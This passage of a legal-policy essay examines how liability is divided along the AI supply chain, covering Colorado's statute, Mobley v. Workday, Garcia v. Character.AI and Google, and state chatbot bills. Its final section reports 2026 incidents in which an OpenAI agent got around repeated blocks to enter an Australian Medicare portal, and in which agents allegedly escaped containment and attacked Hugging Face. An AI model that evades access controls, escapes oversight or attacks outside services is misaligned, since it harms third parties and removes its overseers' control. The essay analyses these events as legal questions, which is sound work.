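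The definition of "developer" determines how far up the chain an applicant can go. It includes firms that make a component designed or marketed for such systems, and firms that deliberately change how a system is used so that the law covers the system. It excludes a component's maker if someone built the component into the system without the maker's "actual knowledge". A general-purpose model developer like A therefore has a reason not to find out what its customers are building. Byte Back (2026) reports that the draft rules of August would extend obligations to "midstream developers", which may cover more of the firms between A and D.

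### A loss of $100,000

Suppose a court values the applicant's loss at $100,000 and puts 70% of the fault on D and 30% on C. If each firm owes only its own share, D pays $70,000 and C pays $30,000. The table shows what happens if one of them cannot pay.

| Situation | Applicant receives under separate shares | Applicant receives under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms can pay | $100,000 | $100,000 |
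| D is insolvent and pays nothing | $30,000 | $100,000, all from C |
| D can pay only $20,000 | $50,000 | $100,000, at least $80,000 of it from C |
| C is insolvent and pays nothing | $70,000 | $100,000, all from D |

If D has no money, the applicant goes without $70,000 under separate shares. Under joint and several liability, C pays the applicant that $70,000 and has a right to recover it from D, but will never collect it.

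Section 6-1-1707 creates no new joint and several liability but keeps whatever existing law permits. In 1986, Colorado largely replaced joint and several liability for ordinary injury claims with separate shares, so an applicant should not count on the result in the last column. In the EU, by contrast, firms liable for the same defective product are jointly liable to the victim.

Colorado's statute restricts contracts between the firms more than the EU directive does. Developers' standard terms often require customers to cover claims against the developer. If C had such a clause, it could pay the applicant $30,000 and collect the same amount from D, so it would have little reason to test for age bias. The statute voids the clause to the extent that it protects C from liability for C's own part in the discrimination. D likewise cannot use a contract to make C pay for D's part.

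As an exception, the customer's promise to cover the developer remains valid if the customer used the system in a way the developer never intended or offered and the developer supplied the required documentation. In that case, C would owe the applicant nothing under the section, but it might still have legal costs to recover.

The ban doesn't stop C from raising its prices to cover future claims, and it expressly exempts insurance. C might therefore require D to buy a policy that protects C. A court could strike down that requirement, because the ban also covers contract terms that have the effect of an indemnity, but C could plausibly argue that the insurance exemption allows it. Even so, a firm can't shift its liability just by adding a sentence to its standard terms.

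### Mobley v. Workday

Under the statute, a developer "may be held liable", but the statute creates no new private right to sue. The applicant still needs an existing law that covers C, and laws against employment discrimination are aimed mainly at employers. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, shows how a court can apply existing law to a software company.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software. All of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

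Workday replied that it only supplied software and that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not alleged that it found workers for employers. But she allowed the claim to continue because federal discrimination law also covers an employer's "agents". Mobley alleged that employers had delegated part of their traditional role to Workday's tools by letting them reject some candidates and advance others. If so, it made no difference that software did this work instead of a person.

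On that reasoning, a company that sells spreadsheets is not an agent, even if an employer uses one to sort candidates, because the employer has delegated no judgement to the company. The agent test depends partly on control, since Workday designs the tools, but mainly on the job a firm has taken on, which makes it an outcome test in the sense used here. The test also matters if a vendor secretly builds its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who knew nothing about it would not have discriminated intentionally, so if the vendor were not an agent, nobody might answer for the intentional discrimination.

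In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary certification to a nationwide collective action on the age claims. People must opt in to a collective action, unlike most class actions. The group consists of people aged 40 or over who had applied for jobs through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and whom its tools had not recommended. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. In July 2025 the judge extended the group to people whom employers had screened with HiredScore, AI features that Workday had acquired.

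Preliminary certification lets the claimants invite others to join. Once both sides have exchanged evidence, Workday can ask the judge to break up the group. The certification does not cover the claims about race and disability. At the end of 2025 the case had not reached trial, and no court had found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

*Mobley* gives applicants a way to sue the vendor, but the rulings do not settle how a vendor and an employer should share the damages. Colorado's statute divides the damages but does not give applicants a claim. An applicant rejected by D might therefore need both, arguing first that C acted as D's agent and then over each party's percentage of fault. The agent theory also suits C much better than A, because an employer that buys a ranking program delegates nothing to a model developer it has never heard of.

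### Where jurors put the blame

Under both approaches, a jury may have to put a number on each party's fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how ordinary people do this when generative AI is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four scenarios, none about discrimination. In the scenarios, a cloned voice convinces a family that there has been a kidnapping, a man follows an AI weight-loss plan despite his kidney trouble, an unpublished manuscript leaks, and an AI system deletes a company's data.

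In the experiment's first phase, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user who prompted the AI system, the company that deployed it, and the AI system itself. In the second, they learned that an AI system cannot be legally at fault and redivided the 100% among the other three. In the third, they learned how the law converts percentages of fault into payments and gave their final division while a calculator showed what each party would pay.

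Of the 190 participants who passed an attention check in both scenarios, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system at least once. Of the 389 usable answers, 97 assigned it some fault. Nguyen and colleagues then looked at where that fault went in the second phase, and the result depends heavily on the measure. The table uses one participant's answers in the manuscript scenario.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
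|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the deployer takes over the AI system's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If all three shares grow in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The participant's actual second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Under the "absolute" measure, the second row is the right answer, and any meaningful shift of the AI system's share to the victim or the user is a leak. Blame leaked in 71 of 97 answers (73%) by this measure. Under the "proportional" measure, which uses the third row, blame leaks only if the victim or the user ends up with more than simple rescaling would give them. That happened in 26 of 95 answers (27%), excluding two that had put all the blame on the AI system and so left nothing to rescale. The participant in the table leaked blame by both measures. If the loss were $100,000 and each party bore its own share, the victim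 would lose $25,000 instead of $10,000, and would have to collect $45,000 from a user who may not have it.

The 73% figure depends on the view that a deployer should answer for everything its AI system does. There are good arguments for that view, including the rule that employers answer for their employees, but a participant who only scaled up the other shares did not push blame towards the victim in a suspicious way. The 27% is better evidence of a real shift, though it represents only 26 of the 389 answers, or about 7%. Some of the shift may also be ordinary changes of mind, because nobody in the first two phases answered twice with the AI system still on the list.

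### Capacity to prevent as a reason for blame

Before dividing the fault, participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had helped to cause the harm, had an obligation to prevent it, and had the capacity to prevent it. The questions come from a psychological theory of blame by Bertram Malle and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues predicted that, among parties that had caused harm unintentionally, those with both an obligation and a capacity to prevent it would receive the most fault, and those with neither would receive the least.

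The prediction worked well for the order of the shares of fault but badly for the amounts. In the second phase, when participants had ranked one such party above another, they gave it at least as much fault as the other in 84% of 381 comparisons, compared with about 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. Two parties with identical yes-or-no answers received shares within ten points of each other in only 37% of 287 comparisons.

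So jurors can probably tell that D was more at fault than C, but whether they assign D 70% or 55% of the fault may depend on who is on the jury. With a loss of $100,000, that difference changes what each firm pays by $15,000. Real jurors deliberate together, which may even out some of the variation. The study cannot show whether capacity matters more than obligation, because it ranks a party with only capacity the same as a party with only obligation.

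The argument from capacity to prevent is also easy to stretch too far, because a company could nearly always have done something more. One participant first assigned no fault to the deployer of the weight-loss system, noting that the system had recommended seeing a doctor. After learning that a deployer with any fault at all could have to pay the whole award, the same participant raised the deployer's share to 10% and asked whether it could have trained the system to ask more about existing illnesses.

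Few participants behaved this way. Learning about a rule that makes liability jump at some percentage moved only 10 of 258 answers across that threshold, though the sample was too small to exclude a modest effect. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable for a harm that cannot be divided between them. The victim could then still collect from the deployer if blame shifts from the AI system to a user with no money.

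That remedy would help some victims, but not when blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers by the absolute measure. It also requires a jury to find the deployer at least slightly at fault. In the kidnapping and weight-loss scenarios, which Nguyen and colleagues wrote so that the deployer had not caused the harm, most participants assigned the deployer no fault.

The study also treats developer and deployer as one party, which is a larger limit when applying it to the AI supply chain. Nguyen and colleagues explain that both are usually corporations, which can settle their shares of liability by contract. That may be true of Microsoft and OpenAI, but a small integrator has to accept the developer's standard terms, and in Colorado the two firms cannot simply assign the liability for discrimination to one of them. The Colorado rule needs jurors to divide fault between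 the developer and the deployer, and the experiment did not test how they would do so.

### The price of accurate shares

The main advantage of relative fault over a fixed split is that a firm can change its own share. If D reviews its results each month and reports a pattern to C, a jury may put D's share close to zero, saving D $70,000. This gives D nearly as strong an incentive as a standard of care would, without making D pay for C's negligence. The incentive weakens if juries choose percentages erratically, but a careful firm can still expect to pay less than a careless one.

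The applicant needs much more evidence than she would under a joint rule. To collect the last $30,000, she has to prove what C did wrong, and perhaps what A did wrong if C blames the underlying model. If she sues only D, D has a strong incentive to blame C, and she may lose any share the jury assigns to a firm that isn't in court. Under American procedure, she can demand documents from the firms she sues, but an expert's analysis of a ranking model could cost more than C's share.

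Colorado's new disclosure duties help a little. After a rejection, the applicant can ask D for the program's name, version and developer, and for the kinds of personal data it used, so she will at least know whom to sue. But D only has to pass on what C has given it, both can withhold trade secrets, and the attorney general cannot make either of them comply during the pause in enforcement. Colorado's law also has nothing like the EU directive's presumptions, which let a court presume a defect when a firm withholds evidence.

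Defenders of separate shares object that under a joint rule, a firm that was 1% at fault might have to pay nearly everything because it is the only one with money. This would be hard on C. But if D is insolvent, either C or the applicant has to bear the loss, and C at least chose D as a customer, took its money and could have asked about its finances, while the applicant only applied for a job.

Some states have compromises. One makes a defendant liable for the whole loss only if it has more than half of the fault, which would not help the applicant here because C has 30%. Another divides the share that a defendant cannot pay among the other defendants in proportion to their fault. If D had 50% of the fault and no money, C had 40% and A had 10%, C would pay $80,000 and A $20,000, so the applicant would receive the full $100,000.

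Relative fault is therefore a better rule for dividing the loss between C and D than for deciding how much the applicant receives. Colorado could let her collect the full $100,000 from either firm, use relative fault to decide what the firms owe each other, and keep its ban on indemnities so that neither can escape its share by contract. If legislators think that is too harsh on small developers, they could keep separate shares and require deployers to carry insurance. The insurance would protect the applicant if D became insolvent, but she would still bear the cost of proving C's fault.

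## Character.AI and Google: when the supplier of a component is sued

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app on which people talk to artificial characters. She also sued Google, which she said had supplied the app's technology. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of heavy use of the app. Google neither ran the app nor put its name on it. Colorado's rule divides fault between firms that some other law already makes liable. Garcia's suit raised the prior question of when an injured person has any claim against a firm further up the supply chain.

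### What Garcia alleged

The fullest public account is the order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in which Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the complaint is true and asks only whether the facts in it would support a claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether anyone was liable, and the facts below are Garcia's allegations.

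Setzer began using the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes sexually. He withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app attributed his troubles to social media. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. She alleged four kinds of links between Google and the start-up.

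| Link | Allegation |
|---|---|
| Staff | The founders developed LaMDA, a conversational model, at Google. Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety policies, and they left that November to start the company. |
| Technology | Google engineers invented and first built the model behind the app. |
| Cloud services | From May 2023 Google supplied the specialised chips that ran the model, in return for a loan that could turn into shares. |
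| Licence | In August 2024 Google made a $2.7 billion deal for a licence to the start-up's model and rehired both founders. |

The licence let Google use Character.AI's technology, not the reverse, and it came five months after Setzer's death. It therefore cannot have contributed to the death, though it may be evidence of how close the companies were.

### A product for claims about its design

Strict product liability applies only to products, and the defendants argued that the app was a service. American courts also generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, so a game is not defective under this doctrine just because it inspires a player to hurt someone.

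Conway let Garcia bring product claims about the app's design but not about the ideas its characters expressed. The design claims were that the app did not check ages, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human habits such as stuttering. Conway drew on a Florida case in which lawyers for a man hit by a car blamed the Lyft app for distracting the driver. That app counted as a product because the claim concerned the software and not any message in it.

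This distinction is hard to apply to a language model. When a character claims to be human, that is a statement, but it may result from how engineers trained the model. If the patient who received the wrong dose sued in Florida, alleging that C left out a table of maximum doses would be safer than alleging that the assistant gave a wrong number.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protects the characters' output as speech. Conway was not prepared to accept that the output was speech "at this stage", so a later court could still decide otherwise.

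### The two main claims against Google

Garcia's first theory was that Google had made a component of the app. Conway noted that technology Google had released to the public would not count as a component merely because the start-up used something similar. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app itself. She also alleged that Google took a substantial part in building its models into the app, because the app "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips. The alleged defect was the model's human manner, which led Setzer to read too much into its words. Google employees had warned of that danger in LaMDA.

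The argument about chips is the weakest part of the ruling. Every large model needs chips, so supplying them shows little about who decided how a character should talk to a 14-year-old. Conway herself cited a case in which designing car seats with the carmaker did not, by itself, make a firm a substantial participant in integrating them into the car.

The other theory was that Google had knowingly helped the start-up to commit a wrong, which lawyers call aiding and abetting. This requires actual knowledge and substantial assistance. A helper that merely should have known is not liable, and neither is one that provides routine business services. Conway thought that Google's knowledge could be inferred from its internal research on its models' dangers. She also accepted that Google had tailored its cloud services to the start-up's needs. In an earlier Supreme Court case, the services at issue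 were ones that Twitter offered to everyone, including terrorists.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman objects to the inference about knowledge. He points out that the judge could not yet consider what Google or the start-up had done about the problem after 2021. Evidence that they had dealt with it might have defeated the claim before trial.

Google said it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Garcia's lawyer called the component ruling historic. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

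For the negligence claim, the plaintiff relied on a Florida rule that whoever creates a foreseeable risk owes a duty if it is in a position to control that risk. The rule ties responsibility to the ability to prevent harm, but the order applied it to "Defendants" as a group. Character Technologies could have changed the app quickly. The order did not decide whether Google could have controlled the risk other than by switching off its chips, which is the question that matters for a supplier.

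### The settlement

No court will now answer that question in this case. Garcia agreed to settle with the start-up, its founders and Google, according to a filing of 7 January 2026 (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The defendants also settled four other cases. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the suit for good cause (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

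The settlement left open whether Google supplied any part of the app, whether that part was defective, and whether the app caused Setzer's death. It is also unknown how much of the money came from Google. Conway's order can still persuade other judges, but it does not bind them.

### The American component rule

Conway's test for component makers matches section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, writes such restatements to summarise the law, and they bind nobody until a state's courts adopt them. Section 5 gives two grounds for holding a component's supplier liable:

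- the component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm; or
- the supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The Supreme Court of Tennessee adopted the section in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), finding that every court to face the question had accepted a similar rule. McArthur Davis worked on a line of metal presses at a factory that made microwave ovens. Komatsu had built the presses, each with a light beam that stopped the line when something crossed it. Another company, Orii, designed the layout to the factory's specifications. The layout put a robot in the path of the last beam, so the line could run only with that beam switched off. Davis reached in to clear some scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed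 his hand. Davis settled with Orii, and a federal judge later ruled for Komatsu, even though Komatsu's technician had installed the presses.

Komatsu was not liable for a defective component, because its presses were safe until someone else arranged them badly. It also had no part in the layout. If its engineers had helped decide where to put the robot, it might have been liable for the same accident, even though the presses were unchanged.

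A supplier can therefore avoid liability on the participation ground by never looking at its customer's design, whereas helping to improve the design exposes it to risk. The official comments reduce this risk by stating that technical services or advice about a component are not substantial participation on their own. But a model developer that spends a month helping an app company redesign its protections for children could still come closer to liability than one that ignores the company's emails.

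A supplier's distance from the deployer doesn't protect it if the component itself is defective. If A's model confuses micrograms with milligrams in every program that uses it, A's position is the same whether it works closely with C or has never heard of it. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a defect in the component is the only ground for holding its maker liable, and the maker has a defence if the defect comes from the finished product's design.

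### Three suppliers of the same model

Suppose C sells a companion app instead of a medicines assistant. Its characters encourage a lonely teenager to give up his friends, and he comes to serious harm.

If A only sold C access to a hosted model on the terms it offers everyone, it did not participate in C's design. For machinery, courts have largely settled that a component supplier who did not participate in the design isn't liable if the component is sound. The rule applies to a hosted model only by analogy, because courts have disagreed about whether even social media platforms are products. It is also arguable whether the model is sound. A warm, human manner is harder to call a defect than bad arithmetic, because it may be dangerous in a companion for children but helpful in a language tutor.

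Suppose that B tunes the model for the app. B's engineers meet C's designers, propose that characters should show jealousy, and choose training examples to match. The comments to section 5 describe almost this situation, in which a manufacturer invites a supplier to design a component that will "perform specifically as part of the integrated product". If the tuned model is a product, B could be liable under the existing rule. But a supplier that simply builds to its buyer's specifications is not liable on the participation ground. B could use that exception if C had sent it a written order for jealous characters and B had filled it without comment, even though B would have known just as much about the danger.

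The hardest case is a supplier that keeps providing its model after learning of the harm. Suppose A, the supplier, has no part in the design but receives dozens of credible reports that C's characters hold sexual conversations with children, and it continues to supply the model and collect its fees.

Section 5 does not mention knowledge. The Tennessee court discussed a 1978 case in which a worker fell into an open pit around a furnace. The furnace's maker knew of the employer's plans for installing it, but a judge overturned the jury's verdict against the maker because the employer had created the pit. The Florida Bar explains that under section 5, a seller who supplies a sound component and takes no substantial part in integrating it generally has no duty to warn about the finished product. So under the usual American rule, knowledge alone does not make such a supplier liable.

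The U.S. Supreme Court made an exception in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), which concerned asbestos parts added to equipment on navy ships. A manufacturer must warn of dangers in parts that others add if its product requires the part, the manufacturer knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to think that users will realise this. The ruling covers only maritime cases, and A could also argue that its model doesn't require anyone to build a companion app.

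Garcia's claim of aiding and abetting offers another way to hold A liable. Actual knowledge would be easier to prove against A than against Google, because A has the reports. A would answer that it gives C the same routine service it gives every other customer. It is uncertain which side would win.

A court should nevertheless be willing to hold this supplier to a duty, though doing so would extend existing law. The component rule developed for goods that leave the supplier's control. Komatsu could not stop a press in Memphis from its own offices, but A supplies its model anew with every message and can cut C off in a minute. The Florida rule about being in a position to control a risk therefore fits A better than it would fit the furnace maker. A would also have to accept and read complaints, because a duty that begins only with knowledge would give it a reason to avoid learning of harm,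 as it does for hosts.

### How much a supplier can be expected to watch

Suppliers have a good reason for wanting the narrow rule. Courts that adopted it feared that component makers would otherwise have to hire experts in every customer's business to check its designs. General-purpose models have even more uses than furnaces. If A had 20,000 customers with one application each, and a specialist charging $1,000 a day needed two days to review an application, reviewing them all once would cost $40 million. Each review would go out of date as soon as the customer rewrote its instructions to the model. A would pass the cost on to customers or stop selling to small firms.

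People usually reply that only the maker of a hosted model can change its basic behaviour. C can tell its characters not to claim to be human, but A can make such claims less likely in all 20,000 applications by retraining the model once.

A court can accept both arguments, because one is about inspecting other companies' products and the other is about fixing A's own. It could hold A liable for behaviour that would be dangerous in nearly any application, and leave C to answer for behaviour that is dangerous only among the users C chose. Some traits will be hard to classify this way. For example, a model that flatters people is a nuisance in an accounting program but may be a serious danger to someone who is losing touch with reality.

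### ChatGPT, where one company fills both roles

The suits over ChatGPT mostly avoid this difficulty, because OpenAI both trains the model and runs the chatbot. Nolan describes suits by the families of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, and a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas, who both died by suicide. OpenAI has denied that its products were responsible for Raine's death. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and that by then more than 20 suits were pending against the company. It also reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots.

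Someone suing OpenAI does not have to show which of two firms caused a defect, or whether a supplier took part in the design. OpenAI can't blame an integrator for poor instructions or a developer for poor training. The claimant must still prove that a defect or carelessness caused the harm, and OpenAI can dispute whether it could have foreseen that harm. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

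The question of how to divide responsibility can return if a claimant also sues a developer's business partner. A December 2025 suit over the killing of Suzanne Adams, whose son had been using ChatGPT, named Microsoft as well as OpenAI. It alleged that Microsoft had approved a model's release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut the model's safety tests short.

### Bills that would include or spare suppliers

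New Jersey's Assembly is considering a bill, A5607, that would treat all chatbots as products. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, explains that a provider could be liable for a user's injury even if it took all reasonable care and did not supply the chatbot to the user directly. The bill covers developers as well as businesses that distribute chatbots or make them available. A committee approved it on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention. In mid-November it was before the Assembly's Appropriations Committee and still needed votes in both chambers and the governor's signature.

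The bill follows a model text from three advocacy groups, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), which makes a provider liable for "any injury it caused a user" through its chatbot. This wording does not mention a defect, so it could reach further than ordinary strict liability. A provider is anyone "creating, distributing, or otherwise making available a chatbot", which clearly includes C. A could argue that it makes only a "model", which the text defines separately as the system underlying a chatbot. But the text defines a chatbot as any automated system that generates information in a way that simulates conversation, and a model that A has trained to converse does that. If a court accepted this reading, A could no longer protect itself by keeping its distance from C.

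A similar bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026), went back to the House Rules Committee in March. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, told legislators that classing AI systems as products was an error and that existing fraud and negligence laws were enough. Under negligence law, though, an injured user would still face the problem of proof that the EU directive tries to ease.

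A New York bill on chatbots that give professional advice would make a chatbot's "proprietor" liable, meaning whoever owns, operates or deploys it. It would exclude outside developers that only license the technology, according to Holland & Knight's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*. For the medicines assistant, C and D would probably be liable and A would not, even if A's model caused the error. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* warns that it may be hard to tell who the proprietor is when different firms train, fine-tune, integrate and deploy a model.

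A second New Jersey bill, A5090, comes closer to the capacity test. Giella reports that it would penalise generative AI platforms $20,000 each time they failed to prevent certain harmful conduct, but would give a defence to companies that had made reasonable efforts. Under A5090, A could avoid a penalty by showing what it had done to prevent the harm, but the same evidence would not protect it from a user's claim under A5607.

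## The AI agent incidents of 2026: developers, users and outside services

The bills in New Jersey and New York are meant for people who use a chatbot. An AI agent can also harm an organisation that has never used it and has no contract with the firms that made it. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government data portal, and in July others attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

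### What an agent adds to the chain

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five features of an agent. The agent breaks a goal into steps, uses outside tools such as databases and web browsers, and carries out steps without asking for approval each time. It also changes things outside itself, for example by sending an email or making a payment, and adjusts its plan when a step fails.

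The medicines assistant can cause harm only if a member of staff follows its advice, so hospital D can have a second person check the advice before anyone acts on it. If an agent orders and dispenses the drug itself, there is a check only if somebody designed the agent to stop and wait for one. The last feature also matters, because an agent that tries another way after being refused may do something its user neither wanted nor imagined.

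Agents bring two more parties into the chain. One is the user who sets the task, such as a consumer, an employee of the deployer or the developer's own researcher. The other is the outside service the agent acts on, such as a bank, a shop or a government website. The AI Act doesn't define agents, but as with the medicines assistant, the model's provider and the agent's provider can be different firms with separate duties. The outside service may have no contract with either firm. Their liability caps then don't bind it, but it also has no promise from them to enforce.

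### The breach of the Medicare portal

Services Australia runs a website that publishes spending figures for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's research team had an internal model look up public spending on medicine, and the agent gained unauthorised access after the site blocked it several times. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The magazine reconstructed who knew what from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister released in November.

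| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and reads public and non-public files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and report it to the national cyber security centre |
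| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the delay and the choice of a public mailbox were unacceptable. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister while Albanese was abroad, called the impact "relatively minor" because the files held combined statistics and no individual's medical data (Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026)). The government set up a taskforce to examine whether anyone had broken Australian law and whether to involve the federal police. It plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

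OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, and that it should have responded better. It also named four agencies whose sites its models had accessed and set up a local taskforce on cyber risk (Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026)). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident (The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026)).

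OpenAI trained the model, ran the agent and set the task, so both the capacity test and the outcome test identify it as the responsible party. The case would be harder if a customer had set the same task using a product on sale. Asking for figures on health spending is innocent, and the customer would not have known that the agent was accessing what it shouldn't. She could have stopped it only by watching every step, which would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

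The delay is easier to judge than the breach. OpenAI knew of the weakness for at least 29 days before telling the only organisation that could fix it. In that time, someone with worse intentions could have found the same weakness. No technical difficulty explains the four-week delay, and a duty to warn promptly would have placed almost no burden on OpenAI.

### Whether a cheap remedy creates a duty

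Services Australia could presumably have fixed its own website for much less than it costs to make an AI agent reliable. In *Deviant Machines*, Georgetown University criminologists Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) consider what follows from facts like this. They studied that year's incidents and allocated the duty to prevent new ones according to control, foreseeable exposure, resources and institutional role. They separate this duty from blame and legal liability.

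| Party | What it controls | Its duty to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, monitoring and the rules for stopping a run | The main duty in five of eight types of incident, including break-ins and invented results |
| Testing partner or deployer | The environment in which the agent runs | Shares the main duty when a single agent crosses a boundary; has the main duty when agents coordinate prices |
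| Operator, who runs the agent and sets its task | Instructions, permissions and supervision | The main duty when an agent coerces or deceives outsiders |
| Outside service | Accounts, access and alarms | Shares the duty for break-ins and for deceiving outsiders |
| The AI system | None of the conditions that produced its conduct | None |

The developer has the main duty in most cases because it is best placed to restrain the agent. Yet Lemieux and Abouzeid found that outside services could have intervened most easily in three of the sequences they examined. One was a software registry, a site where programmers download ready-made code, which could have blocked a provider of throwaway email addresses. They conclude that having an easy remedy does not by itself give the victim a duty to act. That duty also depends on whether the burden is proportionate, what resources the victim has, and whether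 law or contract separately requires it to act.

That conclusion is right, as an example shows. Suppose A's agents might enter any of 200 websites. Each site could fix its weak point for €1,000 a year, while A could contain its agents for €50,000. Nobody knows in advance which site the agents will reach, so all 200 would have to act, at a total cost of €200,000, four times what A would pay. The affected website seems to be the cheapest avoider by far only when the legal analysis is limited to one incident.

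A service that many agents use can sometimes prevent harm more cheaply than their developers can. If a registry spends €50,000 a year vetting accounts, it may stop agents from 20 developers, as well as human criminals. Economists would want the registry to act, and a legislator could reasonably require it to, because the registry invites the public to rely on its software and can spread the cost among its users. Those reasons would not apply to a passer-by who happened to notice the same fault.

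American and English law generally impose no duty to rescue a stranger, however easy the rescue. The strongest swimmer in Miller's example may lawfully stay on the beach unless she is a lifeguard, put the child in danger, or began a rescue and made things worse. France and Germany punish people who fail to help someone in an emergency, but those laws protect people in danger and don't extend to websites.

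Unlike a bystander, a victim already suffers if it neglects its own security. Courts can also take the victim's carelessness into account without treating the victim as the wrongdoer. In many American states, a site that loses $1,000,000 can still recover $900,000 if a jury puts 10% of the fault on the site's own security. If the site had to bear the whole loss because it had the cheaper remedy, A would have no reason to contain its agents.

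Services Australia's position changed once its staff had read OpenAI's email, which gave a specific warning. The agency then knew about the weakness and was the only party able to fix it. Millions of people depend on the systems it looks after, and they could fairly expect it to act quickly. Its duty comes from its responsibility for those systems and its knowledge of the weakness. The low cost of the repair makes a delay harder to excuse but does not create the duty.

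### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* over the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. That is an argument against leaving this protection to outside services on the grounds that they could provide it cheaply.

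The facts so far are allegations. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes a roughly two-and-a-half-day attack by hundreds of agents that OpenAI should have contained in its research environment. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could take destructive and deceptive actions, deliberately left out safeguards while training and testing them, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face reported the attack.

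The suit has two legal bases. The first is California's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The state says OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. Penalties can reach $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations.

The second is public nuisance, the term used in the headline of Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is a harmful condition that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, and the state can ask a court to order its removal. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court held that paint companies could be liable for a nuisance inside homes they had never owned, even though they no longer controlled the paint. The companies had promoted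 it for indoor use although they knew it was dangerous.

Nuisance law can therefore apply to a party that created a danger and then lost the power to stop it. This would help against a developer that says its agents had escaped. Bonta's case is weaker on the requirement of harm to the public, since the agents attacked one company. He has to persuade the court that OpenAI's way of testing endangers many other people, and that the danger continues.

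The suit is for an injunction, penalties and removal of the nuisance. It does not include a claim for damages on Hugging Face's behalf, so Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover its costs. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving the papers, so the case was still at its first stage in early December.

### AB 316 and the defence that the AI acted alone

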